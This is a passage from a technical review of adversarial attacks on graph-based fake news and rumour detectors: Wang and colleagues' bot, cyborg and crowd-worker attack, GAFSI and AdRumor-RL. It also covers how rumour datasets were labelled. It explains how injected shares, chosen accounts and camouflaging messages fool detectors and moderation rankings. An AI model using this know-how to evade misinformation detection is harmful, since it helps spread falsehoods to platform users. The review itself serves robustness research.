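The researchers also ran the attack with one account type at a time to test the value of combining them. Against the GCN on fake PolitiFact posts, bots alone succeeded 42 per cent of the time, cyborgs 38 per cent and crowd workers 64 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for all three together. An earlier preprint by Wang and colleagues gives the same 92 per cent for the combination, but 82 per cent for bots, 91 per cent for cyborgs and 86 per cent for crowd workers, so combining the types added one percentage point to the rate for cyborgs alone.

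Even the published gap may be partly due to the combined attacker having more shares to add. If each single-type attacker was limited to the shares allotted to its own accounts, it could add 100 or 150, while the combined attacker could add 350.

The preprint also compares posts by the detector's confidence. Against the GAT, the attack succeeded on 33 per cent of fake PolitiFact posts with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, but on only 18 per cent of the rest. The main results also give 33 per cent for the GAT. The average over all fake posts must be lower than that, so the main figure may cover only posts in that score range. The published version omits this comparison.

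Another experiment compared direct with indirect attacks, using accounts whose shared news was less than a fifth fake. The direct attack did better against the GAT, by 81.8 per cent on PolitiFact and 147.6 per cent on GossipCop, but worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE. The comparison is unfair, however. The direct attack used 25 accounts on PolitiFact and 250 on GossipCop, and targeted posts with fewer than ten shares. The reported improvements are correct only if the indirect rates are the 33 and 21 per cent from the main results, which came from far more accounts.

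### Posts with many sharers

As in the first section's example, averaging makes it harder to change the verdict on a popular post. Suppose four accounts with suspicion scores of 0.9 have shared the water post, and the attacker adds two accounts with scores of 0.1. The average drops from 0.9 to

$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.1}{6} \approx 0.63.$$

If 100 accounts with scores of 0.9 have shared it, the same two accounts lower the average only to

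$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.1}{102} \approx 0.88.$$

Adding $k$ accounts to $n$ existing ones moves the average a fraction $k/(n+k)$ of the way towards the new accounts' score. To bring the second post down to 0.63, the attacker would need 50 accounts instead of two.

To test this, Wang and colleagues grouped fake posts by number of shares and attacked them with crowd workers only, ten on PolitiFact and fifty on GossipCop. The table gives success rates in per cent.

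| Shares of the post | PolitiFact: GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE | GossipCop: GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 16 | 30 | 21 | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| 10 to 99 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 100 or more | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The attack's success rate against the GCN on PolitiFact fell from 30 per cent on posts with fewer than ten shares to 6 per cent on those with a hundred or more. The other detectors show the same pattern on both datasets, as expected from the averaging example. But the figures again include mistakes made before the attack. The detector may have made fewer of these on popular posts, which give it more sharers to learn from, and this could explain part of the fall.

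A new rumour lacks this protection because few people have shared it yet, so an attacker who acts early needs only a few accounts. If the platform classified the post again after a hundred ordinary users had shared it, the attacker's accounts would have much less effect, but by then the post would have reached its audience.

### Why the GCN may be weaker

Wang and colleagues attribute the GCN's weakness to its weighted mean, following *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021). That paper uses the breakdown point, the smallest proportion of added values that can move an average arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$ for a mean of $n$ neighbours, because a single extreme value is enough, and 1/2 for a median. In the example with four sharers at 0.9 and two at 0.1, the median stays at 0.9.

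Chen and colleagues trained GCNs on two networks of scientific papers linked by citations and tried every possible change to a single link of each paper. Adding one link could change the classification of 80 per cent of papers in one network and 85 per cent in the other, while deleting one could do so for only about 14 per cent. This suits an attacker who can add shares but cannot remove them. However, the papers averaged about four links each, while PolitiFact posts averaged 1,850 sharers (though a few very popular posts probably raise that figure), so a single added share would usually matter much less for a PolitiFact post.

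The GCN likely did so much worse than GraphSAGE because of how it treats the post's own text. GraphSAGE usually keeps the post's vector separate from the average of its neighbours, so the text can still affect the verdict however many accounts share the post. In a GCN, the post is one more item in the weighted sum, and its weight shrinks as the number of sharers grows. The breakdown point cannot explain this difference either, because it is the same for a plain mean and a weighted one.

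The GCN also gives more weight to accounts with few connections. In the formula from the first section, an account with two shares in total counts three times as much as one with 26. This gives bots an advantage, even though they are described as low-influence accounts. The GAT can learn to give uninformative sharers less weight, but an attacker can look for accounts that it weights heavily.

Later researchers ran the 2023 attack on their own versions of these detectors, and not all of them found the GCN the weakest. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave the attack a larger budget, equal to the number of accounts that had already shared the post. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) kept the original numbers of accounts while testing a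 new attack, SI2AF. The table gives the 2023 attack's success rate, in per cent, on fake PolitiFact posts.

| Test | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 33 | 92 | 28 |
| Zhu and colleagues, larger budget | 43 | 97 | 56 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 30 | 21 | 35 |

Zeng and colleagues came close to the original results for the GAT and GraphSAGE, but the GCN went from the easiest detector to fool to the hardest. Their random shares succeeded 9 per cent of the time against the GCN, compared with 45 per cent in the original test. Their GCN was probably less sensitive to begin with, perhaps because they trained it differently. A platform should therefore test the detector it uses rather than assume one type is safer.

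### GAFSI and unknown graph types

The 2023 attack works on a user-post graph, but an outsider may not know that a platform uses one. For this situation, Zhu and colleagues designed GAFSI (General Attack via Fake Social Interaction), which adds records to the raw data about who posted and shared what. They call this data the social context. The platform then builds its graph from the altered data, whatever its method. If $G$ is the social context, $r$ is the platform's unknown method of building a graph, and $f$ is the detector, the output changes from $f(r(G))$ to $f(r(G'))$, where $G'$ includes the added records.

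One fake share of the water post would affect each type of graph differently. In a user-post graph, it adds an edge. In a propagation tree, it adds a node below the post or below an earlier share. In a news engagement graph, which has articles as its nodes, it links the water post to everything else that the account has shared. *Revisiting Fake News Detection* (2024) gives the weight of the link between articles $i$ and $j$ as

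$$A_{ij} = \sum_u E_{ui}E_{uj},$$

where $E_{ui}$ is the number of times account $u$ has engaged with article $i$. An account that has shared 25 real stories would connect the water post to all 25 with a single new share.

GAFSI trains surrogates on two types of graph, a propagation tree and a user-post graph. It uses their gradients, which measure how quickly a detector's output changes when an input changes slightly, to plan the attack:

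1. The tree surrogate shows which features of the sharers push the post towards the wrong verdict. GAFSI scores the controlled accounts on these features and discards those with low scores.
2. The user-post surrogate estimates the effect of linking each remaining account to the post. GAFSI picks the account with the largest effect, adds the link and repeats until it has enough accounts.
3. The tree surrogate then helps GAFSI choose where to attach each account's new message.
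4. For the text of each message, GAFSI copies an existing post, chosen from a random sample for its likely effect on another tree surrogate that reads text.

The budget again equals the number of accounts that had already shared the target, so a successful attack can double the number of sharers. The table gives the percentage of fake posts misclassified before any attack, after the 2023 attack and after GAFSI. UPFD is a tree-based design that represents each message by its author's past posts, while BiGCN uses the text of the messages. DECOR uses a news engagement graph.

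| Graph | Detector | PolitiFact: before | 2023 attack | GAFSI | GossipCop: before | 2023 attack | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-post | GCN | 20 | 97 | 100 | 2 | 63 | 57 |
| User-post | GraphSAGE | 27 | 56 | 85 | 10 | 31 | 92 |
| User-post | GAT | 21 | 43 | 70 | 4 | 21 | 23 |
| News engagement | DECOR-GCN | 18 | 57 | 92 | 7 | 23 | 78 |
| Tree | UPFD-GCN | 26 | 39 | 98 | 2 | 5 | 85 |
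| Tree | UPFD-GraphSAGE | 26 | 56 | 96 | 2 | 4 | 68 |
| Tree | UPFD-GAT | 27 | 31 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 75 |
| Two-way tree | BiGCN | 21 | 29 | 91 | 4 | 5 | 63 |

These rates also include mistakes the detectors made before the attack, but here the earlier error rates are known and can be allowed for. BiGCN's error rate on PolitiFact rose from 21 to 91 per cent, so GAFSI overturned at least 89 per cent of its correct verdicts on fake posts. For UPFD-GAT, the figure is at least 29 per cent. The attack was less effective on real posts in the news engagement graph, where the error rate rose from 10 to 37 per cent on PolitiFact and from 4 to 24 per cent on GossipCop.

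GAFSI's advantage is clearest on trees. On user-post graphs, SGA, an older general-purpose method, performed about as well as GAFSI on fake PolitiFact posts. On GossipCop, SGA beat GAFSI against both the GCN (77 per cent to 57 per cent) and the GAT (40 per cent to 23 per cent). Zhu and colleagues explain that SGA concentrates on one type of graph, while GAFSI's attack is a compromise between several.

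Some of GAFSI's advantage on trees comes from how Zhu and colleagues adapted the older attacks. Those attacks choose only which accounts should share the target, so the researchers attached empty messages from those accounts at random places in the tree. In a separate test against UPFD-GCN on PolitiFact, GAFSI succeeded 37 per cent of the time with random positions, 79 per cent when every account shared the target directly and 84 per cent when it chose the positions itself. Most of the improvement over random positions therefore came from sharing the target directly.

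The choice of text made more difference against detectors that use text as input. Against BiGCN on PolitiFact, GAFSI succeeded 14 per cent of the time with empty messages, 20 per cent with randomly copied text and 91 per cent with text it had selected. This fits the results for false replies in the previous section. Wang and colleagues had ruled out trees as practical targets because an attacker would need too many accounts. GAFSI uses many accounts, but its results suggest that the content of their posts can matter more than the number of accounts.

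GAFSI also did worse on posts with more sharers, although its budget grows with the number of sharers. Under simple averaging, the number of sharers would make no difference, because doubling them with accounts that score 0.1 always lowers an average of 0.9 to 0.5. When discussing larger budgets, Zhu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that the attack picks the most influential accounts first, so those it adds later have less effect.

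### How realistic the simulated attackers are

The attacker in the 2023 experiment can see the whole graph and its labels. Labels are probably easier to obtain than sharing histories, because a spreader usually knows that their own post is false and can recognise stories from reputable outlets. The average PolitiFact post had 1,850 sharers, and the average account had shared about four of the posts in the dataset, so finding what else one post's sharers had shared would mean collecting several thousand records. Training a realistic surrogate model would take many more.

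Zhu and colleagues call GAFSI a black-box attack, and an attacker using it does not need to know the type of graph. But the attacker does need sharing records, accounts' past posts and enough labelled articles to train the surrogates. In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained the surrogates on the same fifth of the dataset as the target detectors. An attacker with data from another platform or period would probably have a less accurate surrogate, and the published results do not show how much this would affect the attack.

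Both attacks also assume that the attacker already controls accounts with useful histories. The accounts in the 2023 experiment belonged to real users, and the budget of 350 shares does not include the effort of building those histories. By the paper's definitions, the 50 cyborgs had at least 550 past shares in total, the 20 crowd workers at least 420 and the bots 100, which adds up to more than 1,000 shares, or about three times the attack budget. Software could produce that many shares easily, but the accounts would also need time and other believable posts to look established. Hiring real people avoids the wait, but the experiment includes no prices and accounts for the higher cost of crowd workers only by allowing fewer of them.

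Neither experiment included a system that looks for coordinated accounts. An attack like GAFSI that doubles a post's sharers and copies old messages would leave obvious signs, such as duplicate text and a burst of new shares. The 2023 attack is less conspicuous because each account adds at most five shares. In an indirect attack, none of those shares are of the target post, so Wang and colleagues advise platforms to monitor what a suspicious post's sharers do elsewhere. This would mean watching accounts that have just started sharing reliable news, most of which would presumably belong to ordinary users.

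## Dependencies between posts and accounts in the AdRumor-RL experiments

The attacks described so far try to change the verdict on one post at a time. Someone with many rumours to protect has a harder problem, because a change that helps one rumour can expose another. In *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for this situation, AdRumor-RL. They argue that end-to-end methods, which learn their own features, have difficulty finding a detector's weaknesses from limited and noisy data, so AdRumor-RL learns from hand-designed features. Their extended version, published under the same title in 2023, tests six detectors instead of one.

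### A detector that ranks posts

The detector works on a graph of accounts, messages and comments. Edges join each account to the messages it has posted or reposted, and each comment to the message it answers. An edge also joins two accounts if one has reposted the other's message or both have reposted the same message. A GNN estimates the probability that each message is a rumour. The platform then ranks the messages by that probability and removes those at the top, as it might if its moderators had time for only a fixed number of posts a day.

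The attacker controls some of the accounts and can only add edges between those accounts and the messages they have posted. Each added edge amounts to one controlled account reposting another's message. The attacker does not know the detector's design or parameters but sees its scores after every change.

The attacker's own rumours are the targets, and the aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

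$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{\log(f(v_i)+1)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(v_i) > \kappa].$$

Here $f(v_i)$ is the position of target $v_i$ in the list, where 1 is the most suspicious, and $Z$ scales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is the rumour's influence, which is high if the rumour has many reposts and comments or if a well-connected account has shared it. The formula adapts NDCG, a standard measure of search-engine rankings in which items nearer the top count for more. Without $Z$, and with logarithms to base 2, a rumour of weight 1 contributes 1 in first place, 0.29 in tenth and 0.15 in hundredth.

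The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, but the printed condition conflicts with the researchers' explanation. They say that rumours with a position number above the cutoff $\kappa$ should drop out of the sum, presumably because they have escaped removal. The printed formula instead keeps those rumours and drops the ones at the top, so an attacker who followed it with a cutoff of 3 would want its rumours in the first three places. The mistake did not affect the scores in the 2023 version, which used a cutoff of 0, so every target counted wherever it ranked.

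With that cutoff, however, the scores measure how far rumours fall in the list, not how many escape removal. If the platform removes the top 100 posts, a rumour that falls from first place to 90th lowers the sum by 0.85 but does not escape. Another that falls from 95th to 105th escapes but lowers the sum by only 0.003.

### How one rumour's position affects another's

Suppose a list runs X, A, Y, D, E, from most to least suspicious, and the platform removes the top three. A and D are the attacker's rumours. The last column gives the sum in $J$ without $Z$, with a weight of 1 for each rumour and a cutoff of 0.

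| Change | New order | The platform removes | The attacker keeps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X, A, Y, D, E | X, A, Y | D | 1.06 |
| A drops below D | X, Y, D, A, E | X, Y, D | A | 0.93 |
| A drops below D and E rises above D | X, Y, E, D, A | X, Y, E | A and D | 0.82 |

If A alone drops, D moves up into third place and the platform removes it instead. This leaves the attacker worse off if D is the more influential rumour. To save both, the attacker also has to raise E, which Lyu and colleagues call a camouflaging message. The platform then removes E, even if it is a true report.

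This ranking dependency exists only because the platform removes a fixed number of posts. If the platform removed every post with a probability above 0.5, A's score would not affect D.

The scores of messages and accounts depend on each other because a GNN passes information along edges in both directions. In a simplified version, an account's score is the average wording score of the messages it has shared, and a message's final score is the average score of the accounts that shared it. If one account has posted only rumour A, whose wording scores 0.9, and two other accounts have shared only rumour B, whose wording scores 0.3, the final scores are 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B.

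If the first account reposts B, the account's score falls to $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$, and A's score falls too. But B gains a more suspicious sharer, so its score rises to $(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4$. In a GNN with more rounds, the increase in suspicion would also spread to other messages that B's sharers had posted.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a step from one of AdRumor-RL's attacks on Weibo. They ranked every link the attacker could have added between two conversations by its effect on $J$, and AdRumor-RL had picked the best one. That link joined the more suspicious of two rumours in the first conversation to an account in the second that had fewer target rumours around it, so it helped the main rumour a lot and harmed few others. The researchers chose this step because it had gone well, so it does not show how often the attack chooses correctly.

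### Why end-to-end learning is difficult here

Lyu and colleagues use RL-S2V, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), as the end-to-end method for comparison. It uses its own GNN to turn each node into a vector. It then estimates Q-values from these vectors to choose first one end of an edge and then the other. It adds or deletes edges until the budget is used up, and only then receives a reward of +1 or −1, as in the attack by Wang and colleagues.

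The large number of possible actions is one difficulty for such a method. The Weibo graph has 2,440 accounts and 3,387 messages. Lyu and colleagues used 70 per cent of the data to train the detector and gave the attacker a fifth of the accounts in that part, roughly 340, along with roughly 470 messages. The attacker therefore chooses from about 160,000 possible links at each step, and a complete attack on Weibo has 80 steps.

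A reward at the end of those 80 steps doesn't show which links helped. It is also noisy, because the same first link can lead to a good or a bad total depending on the 79 the attacker chooses afterwards. This noise differs from label noise, which means errors in the recorded verdicts used to train a detector.

Ranking is another obstacle because a rumour's position depends on the score of every message in the list, while a node's vector covers only the nearby part of the graph. In the example above, A's neighbourhood would not show that D is next in line for removal unless the two were connected.

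Links that look alike can have very different effects. Lyu and colleagues describe two possible links that have symmetrical positions in the graph but lead to different rewards several steps later. They also plotted the feature vectors of many links, colouring each point by how much the link had reduced $J$, and found that neighbouring points often had quite different colours. The plot appears to use the features designed for AdRumor-RL, in which case those features only partly solve this problem.

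### Designed features and a linear policy

AdRumor-RL chooses each link to add in two stages, which avoids comparing all 160,000 possible links at once. It first picks two conversations (parts of the graph with no edges between them), or the same conversation twice. One must contain a target rumour and the other a node the attacker controls. It then picks an account and a message within them and links the two.

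The program describes each conversation and node using features from five groups. The examples come from a later paper by some of the same researchers.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Structural | Number of nodes and edges in the conversation, number of edges at a node |
| Social | Proportion of messages that are rumours, proportion of authors who post rumours |
| Influence | Average and highest influence of the accounts and messages |
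| Attack potential | The detector's current scores for nearby targets, how far away they are, how many links the attack has already added there |
| Camouflaging | The detector's current scores for nearby messages that are not targets |

The attack-potential features are meant to capture the graph dependency. For instance, an account near several other targets is risky to link to because a suspicious link could affect all of them. The camouflaging features are aimed mainly at the ranking dependency. A message whose score is close to a target's needs only a small increase to overtake it, so a conversation containing such a message is a good place to add a link.

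For each possible choice, the program joins the features of the two conversations or nodes into a vector $x$ and computes

$$x^\top\theta + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The program takes the choice with the highest value. The first term is the predicted reward, a sum of the features weighted by $\theta$. The second is a bonus for combinations of features the program has rarely tried. The matrix $A$ records the combinations tried so far, and $\alpha$ controls how much the program explores. After each episode, the program uses linear regression to refit $\theta$ to the rewards received. It uses separate weights for choosing conversations and for choosing nodes.

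A linear policy has far fewer parameters than a neural network, so it needs less data. Its weights also give detector designers some idea of what the attack exploits. In a later test with five added edges on Weibo, the most important feature of the conversation to be attacked was the highest suspicion score among its targets. For the other conversation, six of the eight most important features were averages, minimums or maximums of account influence. Because these measures overlap, weight could shift from one to another without changing the regression's predictions much, so the individual weights are less informative than the groups they belong to.

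### Credit for each link

Instead of one reward at the end, AdRumor-RL gives each link a reward based on the change in $J$ that immediately follows it:

$$r_t \propto J(t-1) - J(t).$$

The program then rescales these rewards to a standard range. In the example with five posts, the attacker could first raise E above D and then push A below both. With a cutoff of 0, the first step lowers the sum by 0.04 because D moves from fourth to fifth place, and the second lowers it by 0.20. If only rumours in the top three counted, the first step would bring no reward, even though the second step needs it to keep both rumours out of the top three. The cutoff of 0 measures escape poorly, but it gives the program useful feedback on preparatory steps.

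The reward for a single step still depends on when the step occurs, regardless of the quality of the choice. Early links lower $J$ more than later ones, presumably because the easiest gains are made first, so a mediocre first link can receive a larger reward than an excellent seventieth one. To correct for this, AdRumor-RL subtracts the average reward at that step, taken over all episodes, from each reward. Lyu and colleagues call this average a time-dependent baseline.

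Suppose an attack has two steps and the program has run it twice, with rewards of (10, 2) in the first episode and (8, 0) in the second. The mean of the four rewards is 5, and their variance is

$$\frac{(10-5)^2 + (2-5)^2 + (8-5)^2 + (0-5)^2}{4} = 17.$$

The average reward is 9 for the first step and 1 for the second. Subtracting these averages gives rewards of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a variance of 1. This makes it clear that the first episode made the better choice at both steps. Subtracting the overall mean of 5 from every reward would have left the variance at 17.

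Lyu and colleagues prove that subtracting step averages can never increase the variance. If $b_t$ is the average at step $t$ and $\bar{b}$ is the mean of these averages over $T$ steps, the variance falls by

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(b_t - \bar{b})^2,$$

which is 16 in the example. This is true of any way of sorting rewards into equal groups, so the proof alone does not show that the attack will learn better. The case for grouping by step is that rewards really do fall over the course of an attack. There is also little risk in it, because the program only ever compares links that are available at the same step, and subtracting the same number from all of their rewards doesn't change which is best.

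### Results against rules and RL-S2V

The researchers compared AdRumor-RL with RL-S2V and several simple rules. Each rule selects a target rumour at random or by its influence, number of connections or contribution to $J$. It then links the rumour to a random account with a good record, or links the rumour's author to a random non-rumour message.

In the 2022 version, AdRumor-RL reduced $J$ by 0.2517 on a Twitter dataset with 30 added edges. A rule based on influence reduced it by 0.1923, and RL-S2V by only 0.0126. The large gap on Twitter was therefore between RL-S2V and the methods that used the researchers' knowledge of rumours. On Weibo, with 20 added edges, AdRumor-RL reduced $J$ by 0.0251 and the best rule by 0.0230. The rules, which involve no learning, achieved 76 per cent of AdRumor-RL's reduction on Twitter and 92 per cent on Weibo.

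The 2023 version replaces the Twitter dataset with Pheme. It uses 80 edges for 213 targets on Weibo and 60 edges for 180 targets on Pheme. The table gives $J$ before the attack and the reduction from each method, all multiplied by 100. The AdRumor-RL figures are averages over the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes. RGCN is a GCN with separate weights for each type of edge, and RGCN-G is the same detector without the message text. CGAT is a detector trained to resist attacks.

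| Detector | Weibo: before | Best rule | RL-S2V | AdRumor-RL | Pheme: before | Best rule | RL-S2V | AdRumor-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 62.43 | 2.13 | 0.18 | 8.95 | 40.71 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 2.45 |
| GAT | 63.23 | 5.87 | 2.92 | 10.13 | 39.46 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.34 |
| GraphSAGE | 64.25 | 7.58 | 2.92 | 9.49 | 44.54 | 3.05 | 1.50 | 3.36 |
| RGCN | 56.03 | 2.11 | 0.56 | 4.83 | 40.01 | 2.72 | 1.66 | 4.52 |
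| CGAT | 64.96 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 11.68 | 38.67 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.72 |
| RGCN-G | 58.70 | 4.04 | 2.34 | 5.48 | 45.14 | 7.38 | 3.28 | 10.79 |

AdRumor-RL did best in all twelve tests, but its lead varied widely. Against CGAT, its reduction was nearly six times that of the best rule on Weibo. On Pheme it was only 6 per cent larger, a lead that could be due to chance. AdRumor-RL lowered $J$ by 2 to 24 per cent. Because of the logarithm in $J$, these percentages can't be converted into a number of rumours that escaped detection.

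The detector from the first version seems to be the RGCN-G, since it also used only the graph. On Weibo, AdRumor-RL's lead over the best rule was 9 per cent with 20 edges in 2022 and 36 per cent with 80 edges in 2023. The lead may have grown because learning helps more in longer attacks, where early links affect the value of later ones, but other details of the experiment may also have changed. On Pheme, the reduction was more than twice as large for the RGCN-G as for the RGCN that includes text. An added repost cannot change a message's wording, so text probably gave the detector some protection.

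RL-S2V did better than completely random links in nine of the twelve tests. But in ten of them it did worse than a rule that linked good accounts to target rumours, or the accounts that posted those rumours to non-rumours, and otherwise chose at random. Knowing which accounts and messages were good usually helped the attack more than what RL-S2V had learned about the graph.

### What the ablations show

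An ablation tests the designed features more directly than the comparison with RL-S2V, which changes many things at once. The researchers replaced the designed features with vectors of 64 numbers from a GNN of the same type as the detector, and left the rest of AdRumor-RL unchanged. They had trained this GNN to classify messages and did not adjust it while the attack was learning. They represented each conversation by the average of its nodes' vectors.

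This variant did far worse than every variant with designed features. Those included one that used only the total reward for the attack, one that subtracted a constant from every reward, and one that learned a baseline from the features of each situation. The choice of features therefore mattered more than how the program assigned credit or reduced variance.

That is good evidence that features learned for classifying messages are a poor basis for planning an attack. It is weaker evidence about end-to-end learning, because the GNN's features were never trained on the attacker's reward. The designed features also contain more information, including the target detector's current scores, which a separately trained GNN can only approximate, and a count of the links already added.

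Lyu and colleagues also removed each group of designed features in turn. On both datasets, the targets fell more places in the list at each step, and the camouflaging messages rose more places, with the camouflaging features than without them. This supports the idea that AdRumor-RL raises some messages to push its targets down the list. It does not separate the two dependencies, though, because a link to an unsuspicious message also lowers a target's score directly.

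### Limits of the comparison

RL-S2V performed well in the tests Dai and colleagues designed it for. They had it delete one edge near a chosen node in three citation networks and a graph of financial transactions. Its attacks lowered a GCN's accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points, or 88 to 98 per cent of the reduction achieved by trying every permitted deletion. On nodes outside its training set, and without querying the detector, it still achieved 55 to 93 per cent of the possible reduction. But each attack deleted only one edge, so the final reward was also the reward for that edge. The tests involved no ranking, and RL-S2V attacked each target separately.

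To use RL-S2V on rumours, Lyu and colleagues gave it the targets that contributed most to $J$ and let it change one edge near each, with both ends within two steps of the target. Any node that close is already in the same conversation, so by this description RL-S2V could not join two conversations, whereas AdRumor-RL could. RL-S2V also had few edges to add within a conversation, because the Weibo graph's 10,280 nodes are split into 2,392 separate parts, with an average of about four nodes each. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the changes each was allowed to make rather than from how each learned.

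AdRumor-RL's results depend on the size of the conversations. Messages in the Weibo dataset average 1.3 reposts or comments, and those in Pheme average 0.6. As with the coordinated shares in the previous section, the same number of links would probably have less effect on popular posts.

AdRumor-RL also attacked messages from the detector's own training set. On Weibo, RGCN-G was 97.9 per cent accurate on training messages but only 66.5 per cent accurate on new ones, and GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 100 to 70.7 per cent. The detectors had largely memorised the posts under attack. On Pheme, their accuracy on new messages was between 67 and 71 per cent, while labelling every message a non-rumour would score about 66 per cent. On new posts, a rumour's position in the list would be closer to random, which could make attacks easier or harder, and many rumours would evade detection without an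 attack.

The researchers also trained the attack on the same messages they used to score it. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 80 links, with new scores from the detector after each link. The rules had no such training. A stricter test would apply the trained policy to new conversations, or give each rule 1,000 random attempts and keep the best. On a real platform, the trial links would be up to 80,000 visible reposts, so an outsider would have to train the attack on a surrogate, which the published results do not cover.

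The attacker in Lyu and colleagues' experiments has a lot of information, although they describe the detector as a black box. The features require the structure of the conversations, the detector's probability for each message and the true labels of other people's messages. The attacker also needs to know how the platform builds its graph, which Zhu and colleagues consider unrealistic in a black-box attack. These objections matter much less when a platform runs the attack to test its own detector, because it has all of this information.

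The 2022 results came from a single type of detector. The 2023 version largely addresses this limitation by testing six detectors, but all six are still GNNs trained on the same two small datasets, so the results may not apply to detectors that rely mainly on text or check claims against evidence.

### Whether later graph learners have narrowed the gap

*Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media with Explainable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Lyu, Li and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, compares AdRumor-RL with PR-BCD, a white-box attack that uses the detector's gradients to choose edges. It measures the total fall in rumour probability over all the targets, with a GCN as the detector. The comparison also includes a rule that links influential accounts and messages. The Pheme data used here covers one event, the 2014 unrest in Ferguson.

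| Test | Influence rule | PR-BCD | AdRumor-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo, 5 edges | 3.00 | 4.87 | 4.88 |
| Weibo, 20 edges | 5.45 | 19.52 | 19.85 |
| Pheme, 5 edges | 2.99 | 4.80 | 5.95 |

AdRumor-RL did about as well as PR-BCD on Weibo and better on Pheme, without access to the detector's parameters. But each figure is an average over only the best one to three attempts, and the paper gives no error margins. On Weibo, both attacks lowered total suspicion by almost exactly 1 per added edge, which is what happens when each edge takes one rumour's suspicion from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Any attack may struggle to do much better in conversations of about four nodes, so the Weibo test probably can't distinguish between two good methods.

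This measure also leaves out the ranking dependency. If A's probability falls, the total falls by the same amount whatever happens to D's position in the list. The 2024 results are therefore evidence of how well AdRumor-RL finds effective links, not of how well it balances one rumour's rank against another's.

Lyu, Li and colleagues did not test RL-S2V or a newer end-to-end method. The program they contribute infers an attacker's policy from recorded attacks and uses the same designed features with a linear reward. Two years after the first AdRumor-RL paper, they still call it a difficulty that actions with similar features can have very different rewards.

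GAFSI and the 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues show that learned graph models can guide an attacker in easier conditions. Each dealt with one post at a time and did not have to protect several rumours in the same ranking.

The published comparisons do not separate the effect of AdRumor-RL's designed features from that of the extra information and freedom that came with them. A fair test of the original claim would give an end-to-end learner the same advantages, including the detector's scores for the whole list, the true labels and permission to join separate conversations. The learner could also use AdRumor-RL's step-by-step rewards and time-dependent baseline, since neither depends on designed features. If it still fell far behind, the features would be the likely reason.

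## Wrong, scarce and planted labels in rumour datasets

Every success rate in the previous sections depends on how posts were labelled, and most of the labels come from a few datasets that researchers have reused for years. These datasets were labelled in quite different ways, which affects what a detector learns, how accurate it appears and whether fooling it does any harm.

### Where the labels come from

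Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, traced how three datasets were built. For PHEME, professionals picked nine newsworthy events, and trained annotators labelled each post separately. For Twitter15 and Twitter16, the compilers started from claims that sites such as Snopes had checked. They searched Twitter for keywords from each claim and gave every post they kept the claim's label. To balance the classes, they added posts from other datasets and from verified news accounts.

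According to *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023), the Weibo dataset has 2,313 rumours that Weibo's own debunking service had refuted and 2,351 non-rumours posted by Chinese news organisations. Every rumour in the dataset is therefore a claim that was found false.

FakeNewsNet combines political stories rated by PolitiFact with celebrity stories. Its compilers counted a celebrity story as fake if the fact-checking site GossipCop had rated it below 5 out of 10, and treated articles from the entertainment outlet E! Online as real.

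| Dataset | Who or what decided the label | What received the verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | Trained annotators | Each post | About 5,700 to 6,400 posts, depending on the version |
| Twitter15 | Mainly fact-checking sites and news accounts | The event behind the post | 1,490 posts, 298 events |
| Twitter16 | Mainly fact-checking sites and news accounts | The event behind the post | 818 posts, 182 events |
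| Weibo | Weibo's debunking service, or the post's origin in the news media | The claim or the source | 4,664 posts |
| FakeNewsNet | Fact-checkers' ratings, or the outlet | The story or the outlet | About 23,900 articles |

### Errors, open questions and gaps

Labelling by event takes little work, but it gives the event's label to posts that may not make the claim. Wu and Hooi give an example from Twitter15. Snopes had rated a claim about flight MH17 false because the image was fabricated. The keyword search also found a post that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph, and that post was labelled "false" too. Wu and Hooi don't estimate how common such errors are. They would tend to come in groups, because a Twitter15 event has five posts on average and up to 80. PHEME avoids this problem, although its annotators can still misjudge individual posts.

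Other claims had no settled verdict. Twitter15 and Twitter16 put these in an "unverified" class, which makes up about a quarter of each collection. PHEME's rumours include true, false and unresolved claims, but many experiments use only the labels "rumour" and "non-rumour". An attack that gets a PHEME rumour classified as a non-rumour may therefore have helped a true claim get past the detector.

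Some posts contain too little information for anyone to judge whether they are true. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts assessed 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. All eight found that at least half could not be checked without searching for evidence. Even with a web search, fewer than three quarters of the claims from PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 were checkable. The exact shares are uncertain because the sample had only about 42 claims per dataset, but examples are easy to find. One PHEME post reads "Police are leaving now", followed by the hashtag for Ferguson and a link.

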